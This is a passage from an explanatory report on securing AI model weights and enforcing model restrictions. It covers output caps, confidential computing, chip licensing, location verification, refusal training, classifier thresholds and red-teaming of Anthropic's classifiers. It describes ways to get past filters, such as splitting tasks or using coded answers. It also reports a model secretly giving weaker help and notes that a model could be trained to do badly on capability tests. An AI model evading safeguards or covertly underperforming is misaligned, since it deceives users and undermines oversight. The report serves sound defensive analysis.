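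A public service can hardly work at that speed. Suppose one server produces 2,000 tokens per second for all its users, at four bytes per token. It would send out about 250 gigabytes of text a year, five times what the cap allows. A thousand such servers would send out a terabyte every day and a half. Thieves who controlled them could hide the weights inside ordinary-looking answers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes countering covert copying of the weights by checking whether outgoing answers are ones the model would have produced. The aim is to make such copying take days or years instead of minutes or hours, as a step from SL3 to SL4.

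RAND's experts disagreed sharply about caps on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and little burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides may be right, since a cap suits a research cluster that returns a few charts and test scores far better than it suits a busy chatbot. Thiergart and colleagues say the method assumes a model much larger than the output people need from it. It would therefore stop working if small models became dangerous.

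A developer can also make the weights harder to steal. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* examines three ways to do this: making the weights harder to compress, changing them regularly so that pieces copied at different times don't fit together, and adding a hidden watermark. The watermark can't stop a theft but may help trace the copy.

### What thieves have taken so far

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The two are LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. People used the leaked file even though it was a compressed copy, which is consistent with RAND's advice on file size. Both leaks seem to have come from someone who was allowed to have the weights, so a stronger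 firewall at the developer would not have prevented them.

In the best-known prosecution, which concerns documents, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, in March 2024 with taking more than 500 confidential files while secretly working with Chinese companies. The files described the chips and software of Google's AI data centres, and he had uploaded them to a personal account over about a year. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. A cap on data transfers set to stop a terabyte of weights would have let the documents through because they take up very little space.

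Outsiders have taken code and correspondence as well. RAND cites the hacker group Lapsus\$, which stole source code from Microsoft, and Bengio and colleagues mention intruders in Microsoft's email systems. Stolen code or designs can save a competitor years of research, but the competitor still has to find the data and chips for a training run and pay for it, which it wouldn't have to do with stolen weights. Documents about a company's security can lead to a later theft of weights, and RAND wants companies to treat such documents as sensitive from SL4 on.

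Criminals can also steal access to a model without copying its weights. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) describes a decoy that the security company Symantec set up to look like an unprotected AI service. The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests, many of them probes for usable models or attempts to log in with stolen keys. One group sent it full instructions for an automated hacking campaign. Symantec calls this theft of access LLMjacking. The victim pays for the criminal's use of the model, and the criminal stays hidden from the provider. The victim can end the theft by changing a key or closing the server, but neither step would stop someone who had copied the weights.

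The RAND study makes the lack of confirmed weight thefts up to December 2025 even less reassuring. It reports that most advanced intruders stay in a system for years before anyone discovers them, and that many of the national security experts said the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

### The price in partners, research and speed

Every partner that receives a copy of the weights has its own buildings, administrators and suppliers, and a thief can target the weakest of them. RAND's SL3 bars third-party services from accessing the weights, but it allows a developer to store them with a cloud company, on a network reserved for sensitive data and on machines that no other customer shares. RAND doubts that standard cloud service can meet SL4, because the developer's hardware would need at least its own room.

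Customer demand can lead developers to allow copies of the weights in more places. Many businesses want to use a model inside the cloud where they already keep their data, which is why three cloud companies sell Claude Fable 5. A partner that passes requests on to the developer's machines adds little risk to the weights, but one that runs its own copy adds a lot. Chips that decrypt the weights only internally could reduce the risk from partners that run their own copies.

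These protections also make research harder. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, require full access to the weights, which violates the SL3 rules. Researchers can still use them in a sealed room with no outside connections, but that is expensive and hard to offer to many people. Some of this research could make models safer, so a developer may have to choose between protecting a restriction from thieves and learning how to improve it.

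The burdens are heaviest at SL5. In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the weights stay in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines that each fit inside one building. Code must pass tests and receive a digital signature before it can run there. No network may connect two enclaves directly, and any transfer above the cap must travel on encrypted drives. This might rule out training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues speculatively suggest that sites could instead exchange training updates once a day by physical delivery, whereas chips in an ordinary training run exchange them continually. RAND adds that staff may not connect an outside device to fix a fault, even if the whole system is down.

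RAND's experts differed widely in their estimates of the total cost of protecting weights, and a company that pays it alone risks falling behind. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, an overview of current efforts, says developers' security teams are trying to improve protection without slowing development. It also notes that most known leading Chinese models are open-weight, so their weights don't need guarding.

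The current draft of SL5 also wouldn't protect a model that the public uses. It calls for a network with no outside connections, and it is mainly meant to guard models that a developer uses internally to automate AI research. For public services, RAND proposed a tamper-proof device that would hold the weights and answer requests without ever releasing them. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device. Without one, a developer could protect its internal research models better than the hosted models whose restrictions it has to enforce against millions of users.

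## Tying the weights to approved hardware

Some AI chips offer confidential computing, a weaker version of the tamper-proof device that RAND proposed. The developer ships the weights encrypted, and a machine receives the key only after proving which software it is running. A developer could then put a model in someone else's building without giving them a usable copy. No product on sale matches RAND's proposed device, at least against a determined state.

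Some researchers also want chips to enforce rules of their own. For example, a chip might stop working when its licence expires or it leaves an approved country. Most of these proposals are still designs.

### How a machine gets the key

A model in use is harder to protect than a file in storage because the chip has to do arithmetic on unencrypted weights. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes them as too immature for large models. Confidential computing keeps the readable weights inside a protected part of a machine, called an enclave. The hardware keeps every other program, including the operating system, out of the enclave's memory and disables the debugging tools that an engineer could use to look inside.

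Suppose a cloud company runs a model for a developer. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, a separate key service holds the key, and the exchange goes like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and stores the file with the cloud company. Nobody can use the file without the key, so the storage needs less protection than the enclave does.
2. The cloud company starts the enclave, which contains a program for loading and running models. The hardware computes a hash of the software, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
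3. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can lock a message with the public key, but only the private key opens it, and the private key stays in the enclave.
4. The hardware signs a document containing the hashes and the public key. This is the attestation.
5. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones the developer approved. If they match, it locks the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it over.
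6. The enclave unlocks the decryption key, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests.

The cloud company carries all of these messages but can't decrypt the last one, because it doesn't have the private key. It also can't substitute its own public key, because the hardware's signature covers the original key.

Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether the program is safe. A program that leaks weights will pass every check if the developer has approved it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want all parties to be able to read the source code. They also suggest that each party build the program independently and compare the results, so that an intruder in one company's build system can't change the program undetected.

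The security of the arrangement depends a lot on where the key service runs:

| Location of the key service | Who could obtain the key | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's account with the cloud company that runs the model | Anyone who takes over that account or the cloud company | Few, which is why it is the convenient choice |
| The developer's own machine elsewhere | Anyone who breaks into that machine | The developer must build the service, check attestations correctly and secure the connection |
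| Inside the enclave | Someone who breaks the enclave | Some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key |

An intruder with an administrator's password can defeat the cloud-account version by editing the access policy, without touching the hardware. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the key service to be inside the enclave. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

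Commercial designs divide the work among more companies. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider sets the conditions for releasing the key and a separate authority applies them. According to its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI company Cohere sells a service in which Intel checks the attestation, so customers don't have to rely on Cohere to do it.

### What the developer gains and loses

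Because the developer chooses which program gets the key, it can choose one that includes safeguards. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a small trusted loader that decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip. It suggests that the loader could one day refuse to run the model on a request unless a safety classifier has signed it, or could cap outgoing data. An intruder who controlled the rest of the server would still have to get requests past the classifier. But the signature would only prove that the classifier had approved the request, so a jailbreak that fools the classifier on an ordinary server would also work here.

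Confidential computing could also let developers use more hosts, since a host with an encrypted copy has much less to steal. NVIDIA's design covers machines on a customer's own premises, where NVIDIA says the model provider keeps exclusive control of the weights. A hospital that now has to use an open-weight model to keep patient records in the building could use a closed one instead.

The hospital may also want to hide its requests from the developer. It can encrypt them so that only the enclave can read them, and a classifier inside the enclave can still block some of them. But the developer loses a safeguard that Anthropic uses with Fable 5, because its staff can no longer search a month of conversations for patterns of misuse.

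Withdrawing the model may take longer too. The developer can refuse to release the key the next time a machine requests it, but an enclave that already has the key can keep running the model until it restarts, unless its program requires it to renew the key regularly.

Some thefts remain possible. The weights usually exist in readable form when training ends, so a thief who finds a forgotten backup from that point can bypass all later encryption. NVIDIA also excludes several threats from its design, including flaws in the approved software, a compromised key administrator, physical attacks and side channels, which are indirect clues such as timing or power use. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a nosy data-centre administrator but falls well short of stopping RAND's most capable attackers.

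### Licences and cluster limits

In confidential computing, a developer withholds the key to one model, whereas on-chip governance would restrict the chip itself, whichever model its owner wants to run. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes putting a security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had up-to-date software and, where the rules required one, a valid operating licence.

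The manufacturer or a regulator would sign each licence for a particular chip and a limited period. The module would check the signature and expiry date without a permanent connection to the chip's licensor, which is why researchers call the scheme offline licensing. If the authorities learned that a smuggler had the chip, they could stop renewing its licence.

If a licence lasts $L$ days and the decision to stop the chip comes at a random moment, the chip keeps working for $L/2$ more days on average. With a 90-day licence, that is 45 days, whereas Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in less than a day. Shorter licences would reduce the delay but make it more likely that a missed renewal disables a legitimate owner's chip. A licence of any length does not restrict what the chip does while it is valid, unless someone ties it to further checks.

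O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that leading developers typically train large models on clusters of more than 100,000 advanced chips with very fast connections between them. If chips encrypted those connections and communicated only with approved chips, a regulator could limit the size of these clusters. Encryption would also make it harder to steal weights as they move between chips.

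A cap like this does little to enforce a restriction on a finished model. Eight chips can run Kimi K2, so any cap loose enough for ordinary business use would also let someone run a stolen model. The cap could help indirectly by slowing a rival who wants to train an equally capable model without the restriction.

### Location checks

Export controls created most of the demand for location checks. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found \$1 billion of NVIDIA chips reaching China in three months. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in the article, says a shell company in a country such as Malaysia often imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China.

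To check a chip's location, a server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. The time this takes limits how far away the chip can be:

$$d \le \frac{v\,t}{2}$$

Here $t$ is the round-trip time and $v$ is the speed of a signal in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur.

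A smuggler can delay the chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can seem further away than it is but never nearer. Slow networks also make honest owners' chips seem further away, so the servers need to be fairly close to the chips. The check also relies on the chip's signing key staying secret, because a machine in Malaysia with a copy of the key could answer for a chip in China.

Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and every location check will correctly show that the chips are in Malaysia.

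### Flexible rules

The most ambitious proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, the subject of three reports commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could inspect everything passing in either direction. Its rules would be software, so governments could change them without replacing the hardware. For example, the processor might require an update every three months and block the AI chip if the owner didn't install it.

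The rules could cover the mechanisms above and more. A guarantee processor could limit how much computation goes into training a model, or require tests during training and stop the training if the model became too capable. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a developer might train a model to do badly on the tests, which nobody yet knows how to rule out. For deployed models, the most useful rule is probably what they call controlled deployment. A model could leave the machine where it was trained only in encrypted form, and could be decrypted only on approved chips with its safeguards in place.

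Controlled deployment could also protect customers from the developer. Petrie and colleagues suggest giving another state irrevocable, private access to a model that it can use but not copy or alter. Under this arrangement, foreign customers would have kept access to Fable 5 during the June 2026 order, with its safeguards in place. But the developer needs to update the classifier when someone finds a new jailbreak. If updates are compulsory, whoever controls them can also cut the customer off. If they are optional, a malicious customer can keep the old classifier and use the jailbreak indefinitely.

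A rule enforced on a chip can't determine why someone is using a model. A chip can check a signature, count operations or measure a delay with some precision. But Petrie and colleagues note that when someone uses a model to look for security flaws, the hardware can't distinguish an intent to repair the flaws from an intent to exploit them. The computation is the same in both cases. Fable 5's classifiers have this difficulty too, and moving them into a sealed case doesn't provide any more information about the user.

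### What exists in late 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer versions of confidential computing, and NVIDIA's H100 chips support it directly. Support is less complete for large models. In June 2025 Anthropic said that some AI chips still lacked full support and that it would rely on its cloud providers for physical security in the meantime. Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that the versions on AI chips didn't yet support jobs spread across several chips, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would. A model like Kimi K2 needs that support because it doesn't fit on one chip.

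Many of the parts for on-chip licensing also exist. CNAS gives the example of the iPhone, which uses on-chip security to keep out unauthorised apps. In 2024 CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to make such features secure enough for AI chips. FlexHEGs are further off, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls them conceptual. It recommends working on licences and cluster limits in parallel instead of waiting for the full design.

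Location software has advanced fastest, largely under pressure from Congress. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Reports differ on what that version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeats a congressional press release's claim that it requires location verification. But according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), it did not force companies to install location tracking or remote shutdown, and it accepted existing business practices as security mechanisms.

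The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the act was part of the Senate's annual defence bill by November. In early December the last senator whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final package. Eastland says in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the act would have the Commerce Department require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad. The "or" could matter a great deal, since careful record-keeping might satisfy the requirement. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

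NVIDIA and other companies had argued, through an industry group, that tracking was untested and perhaps infeasible. At the end of November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require smaller AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for US government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, but an audit tool for cooperative customers is much easier to build than a lock that a smuggler can't remove. Neither the software nor the act controls which model a chip runs.

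### Objections and replies

Anyone who owns a chip can take it to a laboratory and attack it for as long as they like. CNAS concedes that commercial security features generally aren't designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware. The FlexHEG proposal is to enclose the chip in a case that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering and can also destroy the chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes putting thousands of small security blocks throughout the chip, each checking for authorisation separately, so an attacker has no single part to disable. CNAS suggests a cheaper first step, which is to combine inspections with chips that show visible signs of tampering. Inspections would deter a company that wants to keep buying chips, but they wouldn't deter a government that has stopped letting inspectors in.

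How much a physical attack matters depends on what the hardware protects. Suppose it costs \$20,000 to defeat the protection on one chip. Removing licence restrictions from 100,000 chips would then cost \$2 billion, a serious obstacle. Stealing a model from an eight-chip server would cost \$160,000, far less than the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training costs, and the thief needs to succeed only once. So imperfect hardware may be good enough to enforce licences but not to protect valuable weights. This assumes the attacker has to repeat the attack on each chip. A software flaw shared by all the chips would make it cheap to remove the licence restrictions too, at least until the owners were required to install a fix.

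Millions of chips without any of these mechanisms are already in use. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) proposes adding licences to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls them. It estimates that this could take less than a year for chips with certain common security features. But the owner of a smuggled chip has a strong incentive to refuse the update.

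Supporters can reply that old chips will matter less over time. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year and every new chip had a licence, unlicensed chips would provide only an eighth of the total after three years. That would make it hard to train a leading model on unlicensed chips, but it would hardly affect someone who wants to run a stolen model, because eight old chips can run one for as long as they work.

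Critics also worry that a lock controlled by a manufacturer or government is a back door. struct (2024), a blogger who commented on the RAND and CNAS proposals, compares them to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films and games they have bought. CNAS answers that a licence requires neither secret monitoring nor hidden access, since the chip only checks a signature. This addresses the worry about spying better than the worry about control, because whoever signs the licences can still shut down a country's data centres by refusing to renew them, and anyone who steals the signing key can license any chip.

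FlexHEG supporters would publish the design for anyone to inspect and require several rival states to approve each rule. This should stop one government from using the chips against its opponents, but it wouldn't stop several governments from agreeing on an oppressive rule. The approval requirement might also delay an urgent security update while the states argue over it.

To protect privacy, the reports propose that chips reveal as little as possible. For instance, a group of chips could confirm that a training run stayed below a legal limit without revealing its exact size or data. O'Gara and colleagues still list government surveillance and leaks of trade secrets among the unsolved problems. Privacy may be easier to protect when checking how much computing someone used than what they used it for, because checking the use requires examining the content.

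Buyers might also switch to suppliers whose chips lack these controls. For now they have few alternatives, because a handful of companies, mostly in the United States and allied countries, design and make nearly all the most advanced AI chips. CNAS (2024) also suggests rewarding manufacturers by exempting chips with approved security features from new export restrictions. That would appeal to buyers who otherwise couldn't get the chips. But a country that can make its own chips can leave the system, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge, and China is trying hard to do so. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports allegations that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to obtain more than two million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

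A buyer couldn't avoid confidential computing so easily by switching chip suppliers. If a developer releases the decryption key only to approved chips, its encrypted model won't run on a rival manufacturer's hardware. This constrains the buyer only while they want that particular model, since an open-weight model needs no key and can run on either manufacturer's chips.

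## Training refusals and filtering requests

An approved model running on an approved chip will answer harmful requests as readily as harmless ones unless the model or a system around it can distinguish between them. Developers build this distinction into the weights through refusal training, and run classifiers alongside the model to catch what the training misses.

### How a model learns to refuse

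A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection that includes chemistry textbooks and discussions of hacking. The developer then fine-tunes it into an assistant. People or other models compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the model is trained to give more answers like the preferred ones. Raters prefer the more helpful answer for most requests, but they prefer a refusal when the request is harmful.

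In a common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate scoring model learns to predict these preferences. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The main model is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Suppose someone bluntly asks for a poison recipe, and a refusal scores 3 while the recipe scores 1. The predicted chance that a rater prefers the refusal is 88%, so the main model learns to refuse. But suppose the same question comes up late in a long, mostly legitimate task, where raters have usually rewarded thorough help. If the recipe scores 4 there, training favours it even though no rater ever approved of it.

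Training gives the model a tendency to refuse, not a list of forbidden topics to look up. This tendency is strong for requests like those in its training and unreliable for unusual ones. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so repeating a request can produce a different response. If a model refuses a request 99.9% of the time, someone who asks a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer.

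The training also seems to be shallow. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) summarises findings that one common training method teaches a model to avoid toxic material without removing its knowledge, and that safety training often changes mainly the first few tokens of an answer. This helps explain why fine-tuning can remove refusals so easily.

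*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusal training alone blocked only 14% of thousands of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This figure doesn't apply to harmful requests in general, because the researchers kept only attempts that had worked on a model without refusal training, and many of these used disguises designed to defeat safeguards. Refusal training alone was still clearly not enough against people who make that effort.

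### Choosing a threshold

A classifier gives each request or answer a score for how likely it is to be harmful, and the host blocks anything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful content but also blocks more legitimate content. Adjusting the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once, but a better classifier can.

Where to put it depends on what each mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $C_m$ the cost of missing a harmful request and $C_b$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

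$$p > \frac{C_b}{C_b + C_m}$$

If letting a harmful request through is a thousand times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the host should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Nearly all requests just above that threshold are harmless, so a host that is seriously worried about a catastrophe will accept blocking many harmless requests as a safety margin.

The rarity of harmful requests makes this worse. Suppose a service receives 100 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. It then catches 990 harmful requests, misses 10, and blocks about 500,000 harmless ones. The share of blocks that are correct is

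$$\frac{990}{990 + 499{,}995} \approx 0.2\%$$

or about one in 500. Cutting the wrong blocks to 0.05% would still leave about 50,000 a day, and only one block in 52 would be correct. For half the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only about one harmless request in 100,000.

A single block is therefore very weak evidence that a user is malicious, and a host that banned everyone it blocked would ban mostly innocent people. The 10 misses also matter, because they may not be a random sample and probably include the requests that attackers worked on hardest.

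### Constitutional Classifiers

A classifier needs many examples of what to block, and real ones are scarce. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic generate synthetic examples from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. For example, the rules on chemical weapons forbid purifying restricted chemicals but permit high-school chemistry.

A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for each permitted and forbidden category in the rules. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, including with known types of jailbreak. Developers then train the classifiers on the results. To cover a new danger, they can edit the rules and generate new examples. Defining the permitted categories matters as much as defining the forbidden ones, because otherwise the classifier tends to block everything close to a forbidden subject.

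One classifier checks the request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after every token whether the full answer will be harmful. The host can then stop the answer partway through, and honest users can start reading before the answer is complete.

Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, a practice called red-teaming. About 183 of them took an active part. The company offered up to \$15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant getting answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the attacks (range roughly 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports showed a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. A fault in the surrounding software made one attempt look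 successful by letting through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make the service nearly useless. Sharma and colleagues then accepted more risk and built a system with smaller classifiers. It blocked 95% of the chemical-weapons attempts, compared with 14% for refusal training alone. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

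The 4,720 hours and the 0.38% therefore come from different systems. Nobody in the study spent thousands of hours attacking the version that a company could practically deploy. The 0.38% is also for a system that covered only chemical weapons. With a constitution for the wider group of weapons, refusals on ordinary traffic were about 1.74%.

### The 2026 version

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that needed far less compute than the earlier design. One weakness of that design was that its answer classifier checked the answer without the request, so it could miss an answer that looked innocent on its own. The new "exchange classifier" checks both together. It found more attacks but used 50% more compute than the old pair of classifiers.

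To save compute, the researchers first check everything with a classifier that uses little of it, and pass only what looks suspicious to the more compute-intensive classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because it doesn't refuse anything itself.

In the final system this first stage is a linear probe, which uses the numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. In simplified form, the probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds them up and converts the total into a probability:

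$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

Here $a$ is the list of the model's internal numbers, called activations, $w$ is the list of learned weights and $b$ is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. When the probe flags traffic, a larger classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two scores. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage.

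The researchers tested four designs, using eight forbidden questions. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got useful answers to more than five.

| Design | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attack queries | Share of ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
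| Two stages, without probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computation is large and plausible. If the earlier classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run a model, classifiers that need 3.5% as much would add less than 1%. This comparison is rough because the classifiers guarded different models in the two studies.

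False refusals fell by less than the headline comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 2025 study's 0.38%, but when they rebuilt the earlier design, its rate was only 0.073%. Their final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

The evidence on robustness is even weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak, but none that answered all eight questions in enough detail. At the earlier design's rate, their 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. Testers found two on the exchange classifier, and a difference of one is too small to show that the final system is safer. The evidence for an improvement is stronger when the three newer designs are pooled, with 8 jailbreaks in 993,000 queries against the earlier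 design's 13 in 695,000. Using automated tools and considerable effort, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe.

OpenAI's systems from 2025 also have two stages, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that the first stage screens for something different. OpenAI's first classifier checks whether a conversation is about a dangerous topic, such as biology, and sends only those conversations to a second check that uses more compute. Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack. Sorting by topic is simpler and gives every biology question a careful check, but this takes more compute on a service with many biologists. It may also miss a biology question that doesn't look like one. No published test has tried the same attacks on both companies' systems, so it is hard to say which works better.

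### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately set the threshold low for Fable 5. After the model returned in July 2026, the company published the four categories its classifiers are supposed to sort cybersecurity requests into.

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, spyware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a company's defences by breaking in, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
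| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, studying malware to see how it works | Allow, apart from false alarms |

Security professionals do everything in the high-risk category as part of their ordinary work. Anthropic still blocks these requests because a classifier usually can't determine who is asking or who gave permission, and those facts distinguish a hired tester from an attacker.

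The line between high and low risk also depends on other companies' models. If only Fable 5 can find a certain kind of flaw, Anthropic doesn't want attackers to have that ability, but once several widely available models can find it, refusing mostly hurts defenders. A boundary that is sensible in June may therefore be too strict by December, even if Fable 5 hasn't changed.

Anthropic made the safety margin wider than for any earlier model and conceded at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". The margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. According to Anthropic, a minor jailbreak may get a request past the classifier but still reach only material in the margin, which was probably harmless anyway. By Anthropic's account, the bypass Amazon reported in June was of this kind.

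The fallback to Opus 4.8 makes a wide margin easier to tolerate. A programmer with an innocent question about a security flaw still gets a competent answer, though not from the best model. This reduces $C_b$ in the formula above, so a lower threshold becomes reasonable. An attacker sent to the fallback model is limited to what that model can do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported at the launch that the fallback also covers certain requests about biology, chemistry and distillation.

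Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers send most of the work to Opus 4.8. This shows that the classifiers recognise ordinary cybersecurity tasks, but not how well they work against someone trying to get past them.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes early data from Anthropic in which more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. The remaining share, under 5%, isn't comparable with the 0.05% in the 2026 study, because that study counted individual requests and covered only weapons of mass destruction.

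The AI newsletter Interconnects accepted these visible fallbacks but objected strongly to another safeguard. When a user asked for help building a leading language model, Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker help without telling them. Hiding a restriction makes it harder for an attacker to work out exactly what it covers, but it also prevents honest users from knowing whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or the restriction. Anthropic replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible fallback within two days of the launch.

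### How Anthropic narrowed the margin

Fable 5 launched with almost every biology question blocked, including ones about lab results and symptoms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution with advice from experts, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In August the new version cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, by then Opus 5, so professional researchers gained much less than patients and students.

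Launching with a very wide margin and narrowing it later made the model available weeks or months earlier than waiting for a precise classifier would have. The wide margin hindered biologists, because the first classifier was designed to make little distinction between their questions and dangerous ones.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a similar change in cybersecurity. Users of the coding tool Claude Code could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session with the new model, released in September 2026. Part of this drop came from a policy change, because Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. The 60% figure therefore doesn't measure how much better the classifier has become at applying a fixed rule.

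### Why a filter will always miss something

A filter can't determine a user's intentions any better than a chip can, which makes some biology requests hard to judge. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from. An honest researcher and someone planning harm could write the same request for help with either kind of work.

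People can also divide a harmful task into harmless parts. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of ransomware, which consists of functions that ordinary programs also need. Someone who knows how the functions fit together could ask for each in a separate conversation. Each answer would be permissible, so even a filter that judged each answer separately and made no mistakes would allow them all.

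This argument has a practical limit, because the person has to know how to divide the task and reassemble the results, which takes some of the expertise that the restriction is supposed to keep from them. Dividing the task works better for a skilled attacker who wants to save time than for a beginner who doesn't know what to ask.

Glukhov and colleagues also consider coded answers. If a user and a model could use any code, and the filter didn't know which, every innocent-looking answer might be a harmful one in code. A filter that had to block every possible harmful answer would have to block everything. But the model needs to learn the code somewhere. If the user explains it in the conversation, an exchange classifier can check the explanation too.

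Disguises also tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions under two jailbreaks that disguised the text. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who evades the filter this way may get worse answers, though the gap between the two results suggests that a better disguise would reduce accuracy less.

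### Filters and programs

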